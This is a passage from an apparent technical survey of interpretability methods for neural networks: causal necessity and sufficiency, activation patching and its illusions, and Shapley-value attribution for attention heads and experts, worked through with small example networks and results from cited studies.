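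The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a case where both cause and effect occurred, the effect would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in a case where neither occurred, introducing the cause would have produced the effect.

These definitions are causal, and logical necessity and sufficiency behave differently. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) points out that if $x$ is a logically necessary condition for $y$, then $y$ is a sufficient condition for $x$. This does not hold for causes, since oxygen may be a necessary cause of a fire, but a fire does not cause oxygen.

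Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, uses fire as an example. A fire starts only if someone strikes a match in a room with oxygen, so the match and the oxygen are equally necessary, but the match is closer to being sufficient. Striking a match would almost certainly start a fire, because nearly all rooms contain oxygen, whereas adding oxygen to a room without it would start a fire only if someone happened to be striking a match.

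Suppose that oxygen and a struck match always occur together, and that half of all situations have both. Striking a match in every situation would then produce a fire half the time. But a situation without a struck match has no oxygen either, so striking one there would do nothing, and the match's probability of sufficiency is 0. The same thing happens with the AND gate from before, where a corrupted prompt switches off both inputs and restoring only one has no effect.

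The two quantities do not determine each other, but a third connects them. The probability that $Y$ would respond to $X$ in both directions, occurring with $X$ and failing without it, is

$$\text{PNS} = P(X=1, Y=1)\,\text{PN} + P(X=0, Y=0)\,\text{PS}.$$

In the example, this is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$.

To apply the definitions to a network, let $X$ be 1 when a component has its clean activation and 0 when it has its corrupted one, and let $Y$ be 1 when the network gives the right answer. The share of correct clean runs that noising turns into errors estimates PN, and the share of failed corrupted runs that denoising repairs estimates PS. In the AND gate, PN is 1 and PS is 0. In the OR gate, the values are reversed.

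The match is less exact for real experiments. Researchers usually report an average change in the logit difference rather than a count of changed answers. An average recovery of 0.5 might mean that denoising fully restored the logit difference on half of the prompts, or that it restored half of the difference on every prompt and perhaps changed no answers. A component's activation also has many possible values, so "absent" means only that the component has the particular value it takes on the corrupted prompt. PS weights each failure by how common it is in some population of cases, whereas an experimenter who writes the corrupted prompts decides how common each kind of failure is.

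Average accuracy can also understate necessity when removing a component sometimes helps. Suppose a network gets 100 of 200 prompts right, and noising a component makes 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. PN is 30%, but the number of right answers falls by only 20%, from 100 to 80. Tian and Pearl show that such a net comparison gives PN exactly if the cause never prevents the effect, and otherwise gives a lower bound. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt avoids this problem.

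### Can patching show that a component was necessary?

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than their patching results support. It uses the three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation: association (what occurs together), intervention (what happens when someone changes something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case).

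In one of their case studies, researchers find that patching a set of components changes a behaviour and conclude that the set is the mechanism for it. Joshi and colleagues reply that such a result shows only that the patch is sufficient to shift the output on average. It gives the researcher a handle on the behaviour. Other routes may be equally sufficient, so the set may not be unique. Nor does the average show that the set was necessary, because necessity is a claim about a particular input $x_0$:

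$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0).$$

In words, the output on $x_0$ would have been different if the components $S$ had been ablated. Joshi and colleagues place this claim on the counterfactual level, which they think requires a structural model as well as the ability to intervene. A structural model specifies how the variables produce one another and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

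A full recovery from denoising a component does not show that the component is the only one that can produce it. Denoising either input of an OR gate gives a full recovery, so a researcher who tested only one input could easily mistake it for the mechanism. The warning applies widely. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They acknowledge that this judgment depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which may be a convention of the field.

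Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" more broadly than it is used in denoising. They mean that an intervention is enough to change the output, so a noising experiment that destroys the behaviour also counts. Restoration sufficiency, the sense used in denoising, requires the component's clean activation to bring the behaviour back. They recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing the gap.

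The objection to necessity is weaker for neural networks than for most systems, because an experimenter can rerun a network with one change. To work out how a patient would have fared without a drug, a researcher must infer the hidden facts about the patient, imagine the drug withheld, and predict the result with those facts held fixed. Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. Joshi and colleagues say that standard patching carries out only the action step, because it lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

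But a trained network, whose equations are known, is already a structural model. If its computation is deterministic, the weights and the prompt determine every activation, so there are no hidden facts to infer. The experimenter can run the network on $x_0$, run it again with $S$ ablated, and compare the outputs. The second run is the counterfactual in the formula. Pearl allows that reasoning from interventions to counterfactuals may work in the deterministic case, but objects when the result is an average over a population or over unmeasured factors.

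Galhotra and Halpern (2024) support the same distinction in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*. PN and PS have single values when equations determine each variable, as in a neural network with known weights. If a model gives only the probability of each variable's value, PN and PS can usually take a range of values unless one adds assumptions about independence.

Rerunning the prompt still leaves some difficulties. If the model samples its words randomly, the experimenter has to use the same random draws in both runs. As with any ablation, the result also depends on the replacement value and on whether later components are allowed to react. Each result applies to only one prompt. Results from many prompts can give a rate for that set, but extending the rate to other prompts needs a further argument.

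The rerun also concerns activations rather than concepts. It can show that the answer would have changed if layer 5 had taken the values it has on another prompt, but not that layer 5 represents location, because those values may carry other information too. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching coincides with a counterfactual in a transformer. The two coincide exactly for a deterministic run and a specified change to its activations. Their objection still holds for averages, for claims about concepts and for claims that a mechanism is the only one.

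### When a successful patch misleads

Researchers often patch only one direction in a component's activation, because a whole component may carry several kinds of information. This creates another way for a patch to succeed without revealing the mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, ICLR 2024) describes this problem, known as the subspace patching illusion.

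Take a layer with three neurons and an input $x$ that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The first neuron is $h_1 = x$, the second is always $h_2 = 0$, and the third is $h_3 = x$. The output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first neuron carries the same information but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is dormant on every prompt.

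Now suppose a researcher patches the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two neurons equally. The activation has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Inserting the clean value adds $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}v = (0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0)$ to the corrupted activation:

| What the researcher denoises | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
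| First neuron | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second neuron | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Third neuron | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Direction $v$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |

Patching along $v$ gives a recovery of 1, although it doesn't change the neuron that the network uses to produce the output. This works because the first neuron's activation differs between the two prompts, and moving along $v$ turns that difference into activity in the second neuron. The second neuron then produces the right output by a route that the network never uses.

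Noising replaces the clean value along $v$ with the corrupted one, which gives $(0.5,\, -0.5,\, 1)$. The output $y$ falls from 1 to 0, so the damage score is also 1. Noising therefore doesn't reveal the problem, and the direction appears both necessary and sufficient. Patching the direction's two parts separately does reveal it, because neither part has any effect alone.

Patching a whole component is less prone to this illusion because it inserts an activation that the network produced on some prompt. Patching along a direction can create a mixture that no prompt produces, such as $(0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0)$. The risk is greatest when software searches for the direction whose patch has the largest effect, because the search selects a dormant route as readily as a real one. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in language models on both IOI and factual recall. They also found an IOI direction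 that worked as intended, located where earlier circuit analysis had suggested the information would be.

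## What does a Shapley value add to removing components one at a time?

Noising and denoising test a component only when the others are all clean or all corrupted. The Shapley value averages the component's effect over every combination of clean and corrupted components, including the mixed ones those methods leave out. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

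### Components as players

Here the players are the network's components. A coalition $S$ is a set of components that the experimenter leaves running while ablating the rest, and its value $v(S)$ is the network's performance in that state. The marginal contribution of component $i$ to the coalition is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

Now imagine starting with all $N$ components ablated and switching them on one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders, which works out as

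$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of the same size as $S$. The formula therefore averages within each size first, and then gives every size from 0 to $N-1$ the same weight. It is the only way to divide the total that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\emptyset)$, the gap between the intact network and one with every component ablated.
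- **Symmetry:** two components that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- **Null player:** a component that never makes a difference gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two others, a component's value for the sum is the sum of its two values.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) give a practical use for additivity. Several hospitals that cannot share patient data could each compute the values on their own patients and then add them up.

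### Equal shares in an OR pair and an AND pair

Suppose a network scores 1 on a behaviour with components $A$ and $B$ intact, and 0 with both ablated. As with the gates described earlier, an OR pair still scores 1 with either component alone, while an AND pair scores 0 unless both are intact. In an additive pair, each component contributes 0.5.

| Pair | Loss when only $A$ is removed | Gain when only $A$ is running | Shapley value of $A$ | Interaction |
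|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing either part of the OR pair causes no loss, so single removals explain none of the behaviour. Removing either part of the AND pair causes a loss of 1, so the two losses add up to 2, twice the total to be explained. The Shapley values add up to 1 in both cases. In the OR pair, $A$ contributes 1 if it comes first in the order and 0 if it comes second. In the AND pair, it contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second.

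This fixes the accounting, but a researcher who sees only two values of 0.5 can't tell whether the components are redundant, jointly needed or independent. The interaction term in the last column does distinguish them:

$$I(A,B) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for the OR pair and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$ for the AND pair. A negative interaction means that the two components contribute less together than the sum of what each contributes alone.

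In a larger network, the interaction between two components also depends on which other components are running. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) averages the interaction over random orderings of the components. In each ordering, only the components that come before both members of the pair count as running. A single component's score is its effect when it runs alone. The single and pair scores then add up to the total, which is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ for the OR pair and $0 + 0 + 1 = 1$ for the AND pair.

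### Between the full network and the empty one

Removing one component from an intact network measures its marginal contribution to the full network, and running it with everything else ablated measures its marginal contribution to a fully ablated one. If ablating means inserting the corrupted activation, the first test is noising and the second is denoising. For two components, the Shapley value is the average of the two results. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each result gets a weight of only 1/144, and the remaining weight goes to the head's marginal contributions to partly ablated networks.

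If a fraction $t$ of the other components in a large model is running, $A$'s partner is running with probability $t$. $A$'s expected contribution is then $1 - t$ in an OR pair, where it makes a difference only when its partner is off, and $t$ in an AND pair, where it makes a difference only when its partner is running. The Shapley value averages this contribution evenly over $t$ from 0 to 1, which gives ½ for both pairs. Single ablation measures it only at $t = 1$, which gives 0 for the OR pair and 1 for the AND pair.

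The intermediate cases can reveal components whose importance doesn't show when they are removed alone or run alone. Suppose a behaviour needs $A$ together with either $B$ or $C$. Removing only $B$ has no effect because $C$ is still there, and running only $B$ doesn't produce the behaviour because $A$ is missing. The same is true of $C$. But if $A$ is running and $C$ is not, switching on $B$ produces the behaviour. This happens in one of the six orders in which the three components can be switched on, so $B$ gets a Shapley value of 1/6, as does $C$, and $A$ gets 2/3.

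### Sampling the coalitions

A network with $N$ components has $2^N$ coalitions, or about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$ for 144 heads. That is too many to evaluate, so researchers sample them. They ablate the components one after another in a random order and record how much performance drops at each step. One order takes about $N$ evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for every component. Averaging a component's contributions over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

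Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts. Once performance falls below a threshold, they stop and count the remaining contributions in that order as zero. They also compute a confidence interval for each component's value, and continue sampling only the components whose interval still includes the cut-off for the top 100. In an image classifier with 2,976 filters (units that each detect one pattern across the image), plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. The confidence intervals reduced this to below 10,000 for most filters, and early stopping saved roughly another factor of ten.

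### Lesions in brains and game players

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did, because damaging one part of a nervous system often seems to have no effect. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple neuronal systems. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* then introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes Shapley values from experiments that damage several parts at once.

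Nobody can test every combination of lesions in an animal. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) reanalysed laser ablations of eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. They had results for 31 of the 256 combinations, so they trained a statistical model to predict the rest. It explained 65% to 80% of the variance on held-out combinations, depending on which chemical the worms were seeking. One pair had a negative Shapley value, meaning that the worms would on average find the chemical more easily without it. Other experiments had linked this pair to avoiding toxins.

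Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection.

Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". An input pushed it towards firing, and the self-connection held it down. Without the self-connection, the neuron dominated the other outputs and the agent froze. Without the input there was nothing to hold down, so removing both restored normal play. If playing counts as 1 and freezing as 0, a simplified version looks like this:

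| Connections running | Value |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Self-connection only | 1 |
| Input only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

The self-connection has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12[(1-0)+(1-1)] = 0.5$, and the input has a value of $\tfrac12[(1-1)+(0-1)] = -0.5$. Their interaction is $1 - 1 - 0 + 1 = +1$. The measured values had the same signs, and this pair had the strongest positive interaction in the network. Removing components one at a time had not shown any effect of the input.

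Neuron 0 itself ranked first among the neurons by Shapley value. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to the self-connection. That explanation is harder to follow, because removing the neuron also removes the output that causes the freezing.

The example also shows that a negative Shapley value is not a reason to delete a component. The input has a value of −0.5, but removing it from the intact network brings no improvement.

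### Filters, heads and experts

Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation to apply their method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. For individual image classes, removing filters chosen by Shapley value hurt performance more than removing filters chosen by the effect of removing each one alone.

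They also used negative Shapley values to repair a network that classified faces by gender. They removed the filters with negative values, meaning those that lowered accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and race. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the method to attention heads. They took XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, trained it on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in 15 languages. The value of a coalition of heads was the model's accuracy on 512 examples with all other heads set to zero. For each language, they then removed the four to nine heads whose Shapley values were reliably negative, without retraining the model. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, and the gain was statistically significant in 12.

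The sign of the Shapley value makes this possible. The gradient method used for comparison scores heads by the size of the gradient, so a harmful head can rank as high as a useful one. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, the largest gain was in Chinese, where removing 18 heads by Shapley value raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, while removing 18 by gradient lowered it to 48.9%. Removing 18 at random also raised it, to 55.3%, so part of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. In seven of the 13 languages tested on this task, no head had a reliably negative value.

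*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) used Shapley values to compare behaviours. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, it computed the values of all 144 attention heads in each of two older English models, BERT and RoBERTa. It then sorted the constructions into 10 groups with similar values. Related constructions often fell into the same group, such as those that restrict which phrases can move to form a question. Removing the top 10 heads for one construction also had localised effects, as one would expect if related constructions share heads.

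In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers contains eight alternative MLP blocks called experts, two of which process any given token. Sampling 1,000 orders of the 256 experts took just under nine days on one A100 processor. One expert in the first layer had a very high Shapley value on arithmetic, language identification and factual recall. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in its layer made little difference.

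They then tested the model on school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single expert with a high value. Their evidence that some experts are redundant comes from these group removals rather than from the Shapley values. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values cannot reveal overlap between units, such as the overlap in the OR pair.

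In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate interactions between attention heads directly. They set random groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero, measured accuracy on history questions, and fitted decision trees to predict accuracy from which heads remained. The trees yield joint effects for groups of heads, which a formula converts into Shapley values. Choosing which heads to prune using these effects kept the model more accurate than using a purely additive fit. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in deep layers than in early ones.

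Sampling is unnecessary when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single head's importance among its three input channels: the queries and keys, which set the attention weights, and the values, which carry the content the head moves. Each channel can hold its clean or its corrupted activation, so there are only eight coalitions to run.

A score called a "Shapley value" may not measure performance. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines the value of a group of heads as the entropy of the positions they attend to most, which involves no ablation. The score also adds half of the information that a head shares with each other head, where the Shapley formula would subtract it. Two identical heads with one bit of entropy each have a joint entropy of one bit, so each should get 0.5, but this score gives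 each 1.5. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 did less harm than removing random ones, which supports using the score to choose which heads to prune, but not to divide credit among them.

### Objections and replies

Many criticisms of Shapley values come from work on input features, such as the words of a text or the columns of a table. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the method evaluates a model on combinations of inputs that never occur, where its output may be meaningless. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) also argues that some coalitions (sets of features) should not count at all.

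The worry is at least as serious for components. A Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, so about half of the weight goes to networks with more than half of their components ablated. Nobody uses such networks, and many of them barely work.

Held and Yang respond by stopping the removals in each order once fewer than half of the heads remain, which deliberately favours the mostly intact network. Ghorbani and Zou's early stopping differs because it skips only contributions that are close to zero. Averaging over $t$ from 0.5 to 1, rather than 0 to 1, gives each member of an OR pair 0.25 and each member of an AND pair 0.75. The scores now differ between the two pairs, but they add up to 0.5 for the OR pair and 1.5 for the AND pair, so they no longer divide the behaviour into shares.

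A component's Shapley value also depends on what replaces the component when it is removed. In the earlier example, where the preference for "Mary" was the product of a constant $B = 2$ and a varying signal $S$, zero ablation makes the two an AND pair worth 3, so each gets 1.5. Mean ablation leaves $B$ unchanged, so $S$ gets all 3. Ghorbani and Zou chose the mean because it preserves the average signal that later layers receive, but the Shapley axioms do not determine which replacement to use.

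They also do not settle what counts as a player. When the behaviour needs $A$ together with either $B$ or $C$, a researcher might treat $B$ and $C$ as one component, perhaps because they are heads in the same layer. That component then forms an AND pair with $A$, and $A$'s share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 even though the network has not changed. Kumar and colleagues show the same effect with duplicated input features.

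They also point out that a single intervention measures only one of the many contributions that the Shapley value averages. In the OR pair, $A$ has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing it from the full network leaves the output unchanged and restoring it to an empty network raises the output by 1, so no experiment on $A$ alone changes the output by 0.5.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, offer an alternative for making predictions. They repeatedly ablate a random 5% or 10% of components and fit one score per component, so that the sum of the remaining components' scores predicts the output. On three image classifiers, these scores predicted the results of new ablations better than single-ablation effects did. The scores need not be fair shares. With so few components ablated, each member of an OR pair would get only about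 0.05 to 0.1, close to the result of single ablation.

Fakhar and Hilgetag defend the Shapley value on more modest grounds. They say it measures how much each element contributes but does not reveal the mechanism, so its purpose is to show researchers where to look. In the Space Invaders network, it identified an input that single removals had missed, and recordings of the neurons' activity then showed why the agent froze.

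## How can one component score high on one measure and near zero on another?

A component can matter a great deal to a network and still not show up when an experimenter makes one particular kind of change. A network small enough to work out by hand shows the main ways this happens. Its input $x$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Four components, $P$, $K$, $V$ and $E$, copy the input. A fifth is a backup for $P$:

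$$B = \max(0,\; x - P - 0.1).$$

The output, which stands in for the logit difference, is

$$y = P + B + K \cdot V + \min(1,\, 3E).$$

$P$ and $B$ write directly to the output. $K$, $V$ and $E$ affect it only through two later parts, one of which writes the product $K \cdot V$ and the other $\min(1, 3E)$. On the clean prompt, $B$ is 0 and the other three terms are each 1, so $y = 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3$. On the corrupted prompt, every term is 0.

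### Five components, five measures

The scores below are in units of $y$, and a positive score means the component helps. The gradient comes from the clean run. For the Shapley value, absent components output 0 on the clean prompt.

| | Gradient × difference | Direct effect | Noising loss | Denoising gain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
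| $K$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $V$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $E$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small change in $P$ changes $y$ by the same amount, because $x - P - 0.1$ is negative, which keeps $B$ at 0. The gradient is therefore 1, as is the difference between the prompts. Setting $P$ to 0 while holding $B$ at 0 lowers $y$ by 1, which is the direct effect. In a noising run, $B$ rises to 0.9 in response, so $y$ falls only to 2.9. In a denoising run, $x$ is 0, so $B$ stays at 0 and $P$ adds its full 1. The Shapley value averages $P$'s contributions of 1 when $B$ is absent and 0.1 when $B$ is running.

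The backup $B$ outputs 0 on both prompts, so swapping its activation changes nothing. Its raw gradient is 1 because any increase in $B$ raises $y$ by the same amount. Removing $B$ after removing $P$ lowers $y$ by 0.9, from 2.9 to 2.0. The Shapley value averages this 0.9 with the 0 that $B$ contributes when $P$ is running. Denoising doesn't capture the 0.9 because it inserts $B$'s activation from the clean prompt, which is 0. The Shapley calculation instead recomputes $B$'s output each time, from an input that is still 1.

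$K$ and $V$ form an AND gate, so each scores 1 when noised and 0 when denoised, and they share the product equally. The gradient with respect to $K$ is the value of $V$, which is 1 on the clean prompt.

**$E$** contributes the term $\min(1, 3E)$, which stops rising once $E$ reaches 1/3. At $E = 1$ the slope is 0, but swapping the whole activation changes $y$ by 1 in either direction. No other component affects this term, so $E$'s Shapley value is also 1.

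The Shapley values add up to 3, as they must. The gradient scores also happen to add up to 3, even though $E$'s score is zero and the product of $K$ and $V$ is counted twice. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are right. $P$, $K$ and $B$ have similar Shapley values despite their different roles.

### Follow-up tests for a low score

Each zero or near-zero in the table has a cause, and each cause has a test that separates it from real unimportance:

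| Cause | Low score | Follow-up test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Noising loss of $P$ | Noise $P$ while holding $B$ at its clean value | Loss of 1 |
| Dormancy | Noising loss of $B$ | Noise $P$ first, then set $B$ to 0 | Further loss of 0.9 |
| Joint need | Denoising gain of $K$ | Denoise $K$ and $V$ together | Gain of 1 |
| Saturation | Gradient × difference of $E$ | Swap the whole activation | Loss of 1 |
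| No direct path | Direct effect of $K$, $V$ or $E$ | Noise it and let later parts react | Loss of 1 |

An unimportant component would make no difference in these tests. For joint need, the comparison is with denoising $V$ alone, which gains nothing here.

A test for compensation should freeze only the suspected backup. Freezing every later part also blocks any effect the component has through those parts, so a component like $K$ would still score 0.

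Dormancy is the hardest to rule out, because the experimenter has to remove the right component first. Removing $K$ instead of $P$ would not have revealed $B$. A negative result therefore rules out dormancy only for the removals that the experimenter has tried.

When $K$ and $V$ are both needed, one may not have to find $V$ to see that $K$ matters, because noising $K$ already gives a loss of 1. Denoising $K$ would also show that it matters if the corrupted prompt left $V$ at 1.

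Saturation can make some ablations, as well as gradients, give misleading results. If the two prompts are equally common, the average of $E$ is 0.5. Mean ablation then leaves $\min(1, 3E)$ at 1 on the clean prompt, so $E$ appears unnecessary. Taking the gradient from the corrupted run does not help either, since it gives $E$ a score of 3 and $K$ a score of 0.

Unlike the other low scores, a direct effect of 0 is accurate, because $K$ does not write to the output.

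### A successor head's direct and indirect effects

Similar splits occur in trained models. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described attention heads that raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They studied one such head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. At each position, they ablated the head and recorded any rise in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right next token a lower probability. They then calculated what share of the total rise came from positions where the right token was the successor of a token the head attended to.

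They repeated this for the direct, indirect and total effects:

| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Succession therefore makes up a much larger share of the head's direct effect than of its indirect effect through later components. Someone who saw only the indirect results would probably not call it a successor head. Under mean ablation, predicting items further along a sequence, such as "third" after "first" (12%), and copying earlier tokens (9%) both contributed more to the indirect effect than succession did. At least two thirds of the indirect effect did not come from any behaviour the researchers had named.

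These percentages are shares of different totals, so they cannot establish Gould and colleagues' conclusion that the direct effect is the largest. If the total indirect effect were large, 6.5% of it could exceed 38.2% of a small total direct effect.

The researchers also collected 64 prompts that continue a numbered list, and on all of them this head had a larger direct effect on the correct token than any other head in the model. A direct effect does not measure necessity, though they present this result as evidence that successor heads are necessary for the task. In the small network above, $P$ has the largest direct effect of the five components, yet removing it makes a difference of only 0.1. The total effects on ordinary text are better evidence, since they show that the loss rises on successor tokens even when later components can react.

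### Removing heads and transplanting them

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) scored the same sets of attention heads by necessity and by restoration sufficiency. It used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 1,600 attention heads, to label hospital discharge summaries with diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The model writes codes one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. The first letter gives the code's chapter, a broad clinical area. A "contrastive" choice is the first character where a code differs from a similar one the model named earlier.

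The data were 100 reasoning traces from 94 summaries. The metric was a margin, like a logit difference but with several wrong answers instead of one. Saha Roy ranked heads by how much they supported the model's choice, minus their effect at positions where the model was not choosing a code.

To test necessity, Saha Roy replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and recorded the share of the margin lost. To test restoration, Saha Roy inserted their clean outputs into a run on another patient's summary, at a point where the model had made a different choice. A recovery of 1 means that the set did as well as all 1,600 heads together. The figures are medians:

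| Set of heads | Share of margin lost | Recovery in another summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter, top 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Chapter, top 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Chapter, bottom 8 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Chapter, bottom 40 | 0.89 | −0.30 |
| Contrastive, top 3 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Contrastive, top 8 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The two measures differ most for the bottom 40 chapter heads. Removing them eliminates 89% of the margin, yet inserting them pushes the other run further from the clean choice. Removing only the bottom eight raises the margin, as expected of heads that oppose the choice. Saha Roy's explanation is that the larger set includes heads that strongly sharpen or flatten the model's preferences among letters regardless of the text. When applied at positions in ordinary prose, with a random letter as the target, the procedure still found 309 heads with a reliable positive effect and 282 with a negative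 one.

Here the high score is misleading. Removing generic heads disrupts the choice, but these heads score near zero on restoration because they do not carry the information about which letter to choose. Removing 40 random heads destroyed only 4% of the margin, so a comparison with random heads would not have revealed the problem.

The jump from three heads to eight has different causes in the two tasks. For chapters, Saha Roy attributes it to the top three heads needing to act together with the fourth to eighth. For contrastive choices, the gradient score used to rank the heads misranked some of them. It overrated one of the top three (0.53, against 0.28 when measured exactly) and underrated the head with the largest true effect (0.19, against 0.64). The two heads with the largest true effects ranked only sixth and seventh. A set of heads can therefore recover little just because the screening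 method chose the wrong ones.

Saha Roy first tested isolation sufficiency by keeping only the top heads for each trace and replacing all the others with their averages. The margin reversed, to about −0.6 of its clean value, whether the set contained 3 heads or 100. Saha Roy rejects this test because averaging about 1,560 heads also removes the general processing that any choice depends on. That is a good reason to distrust the test for finding the heads that carry a choice. Still, the top eight heads have been shown only to restore a choice in a working network, not to make one alone.

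The same ablation can also look decisive or fairly minor depending on when the answer is read. In 36% of chapter choices, the model already gave the right chapter if forced to answer partway through its reasoning, typically 7 tokens before it wrote the letter. Saha Roy removed 16 heads over the 64 tokens leading up to that point. This reduced the forced answer's margin by 1.32 times its original size, enough to flip the answer. When the original reasoning continued instead, the margin at the actual letter fell by only 0.23 times as much, apparently because later heads could recover the chapter from the text.

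### Checking quick scores against exact ablation

Saha Roy also ablated all 1,600 heads one at a time at ten chapter choices in one trace, and compared the results with scores that are quicker to compute. One of these was a gradient score, attribution patching, with each head's average output as the replacement.

| Score | Correlation with exact effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient score, without routes through later attention | 0.36 |
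| Gradient score, all routes included | 0.84 |
| Direct logit attribution | −0.11 to 0.07 |

The version without later attention was a programming error. Saha Roy noticed it because scores at earlier positions were zero, and those positions can affect the current token only through attention. With the error, the 20 highest-scoring heads had 48% of the combined effect of the true top 20. Correcting the error raised this share to 92%.

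Direct logit attribution did better on contrastive choices, where its rank correlation with the exact effects was typically 0.40 among the heads tested. It was most useful for heads in the last layer, one of which scored 0.33 by direct contribution and 0.63 by ablation. A head in layer 30, which attends to the similar code named earlier, scored 0.05 by direct contribution and 0.27 by ablation. Blocking its attention to that code removed all of its effect on the choice, so the head matters, but it acts mostly through later layers.

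Some exact scores are also too small to interpret. The margin varied across identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.046 nats, so Saha Roy treats single-head effects below about 0.14 nats as indistinguishable from zero. A near-zero score therefore shows only that any effect is too small to detect.

### Top-ranked heads that seemed not to matter

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, found an unusual split between measures in Geneformer V2-316M, a transformer with 324 heads that processes gene activity in a cell much as a language model processes words. Biologists have used the attention weights in such models as evidence that one gene regulates another.

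Kendiukhov tested the weights on 280 experiments, each of which suppressed one gene. The question was whether attention between that gene and the others could identify the genes whose activity changed. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not. Kendiukhov then ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships, and zeroed some of them:

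| Heads zeroed | AUROC |
|---|---|
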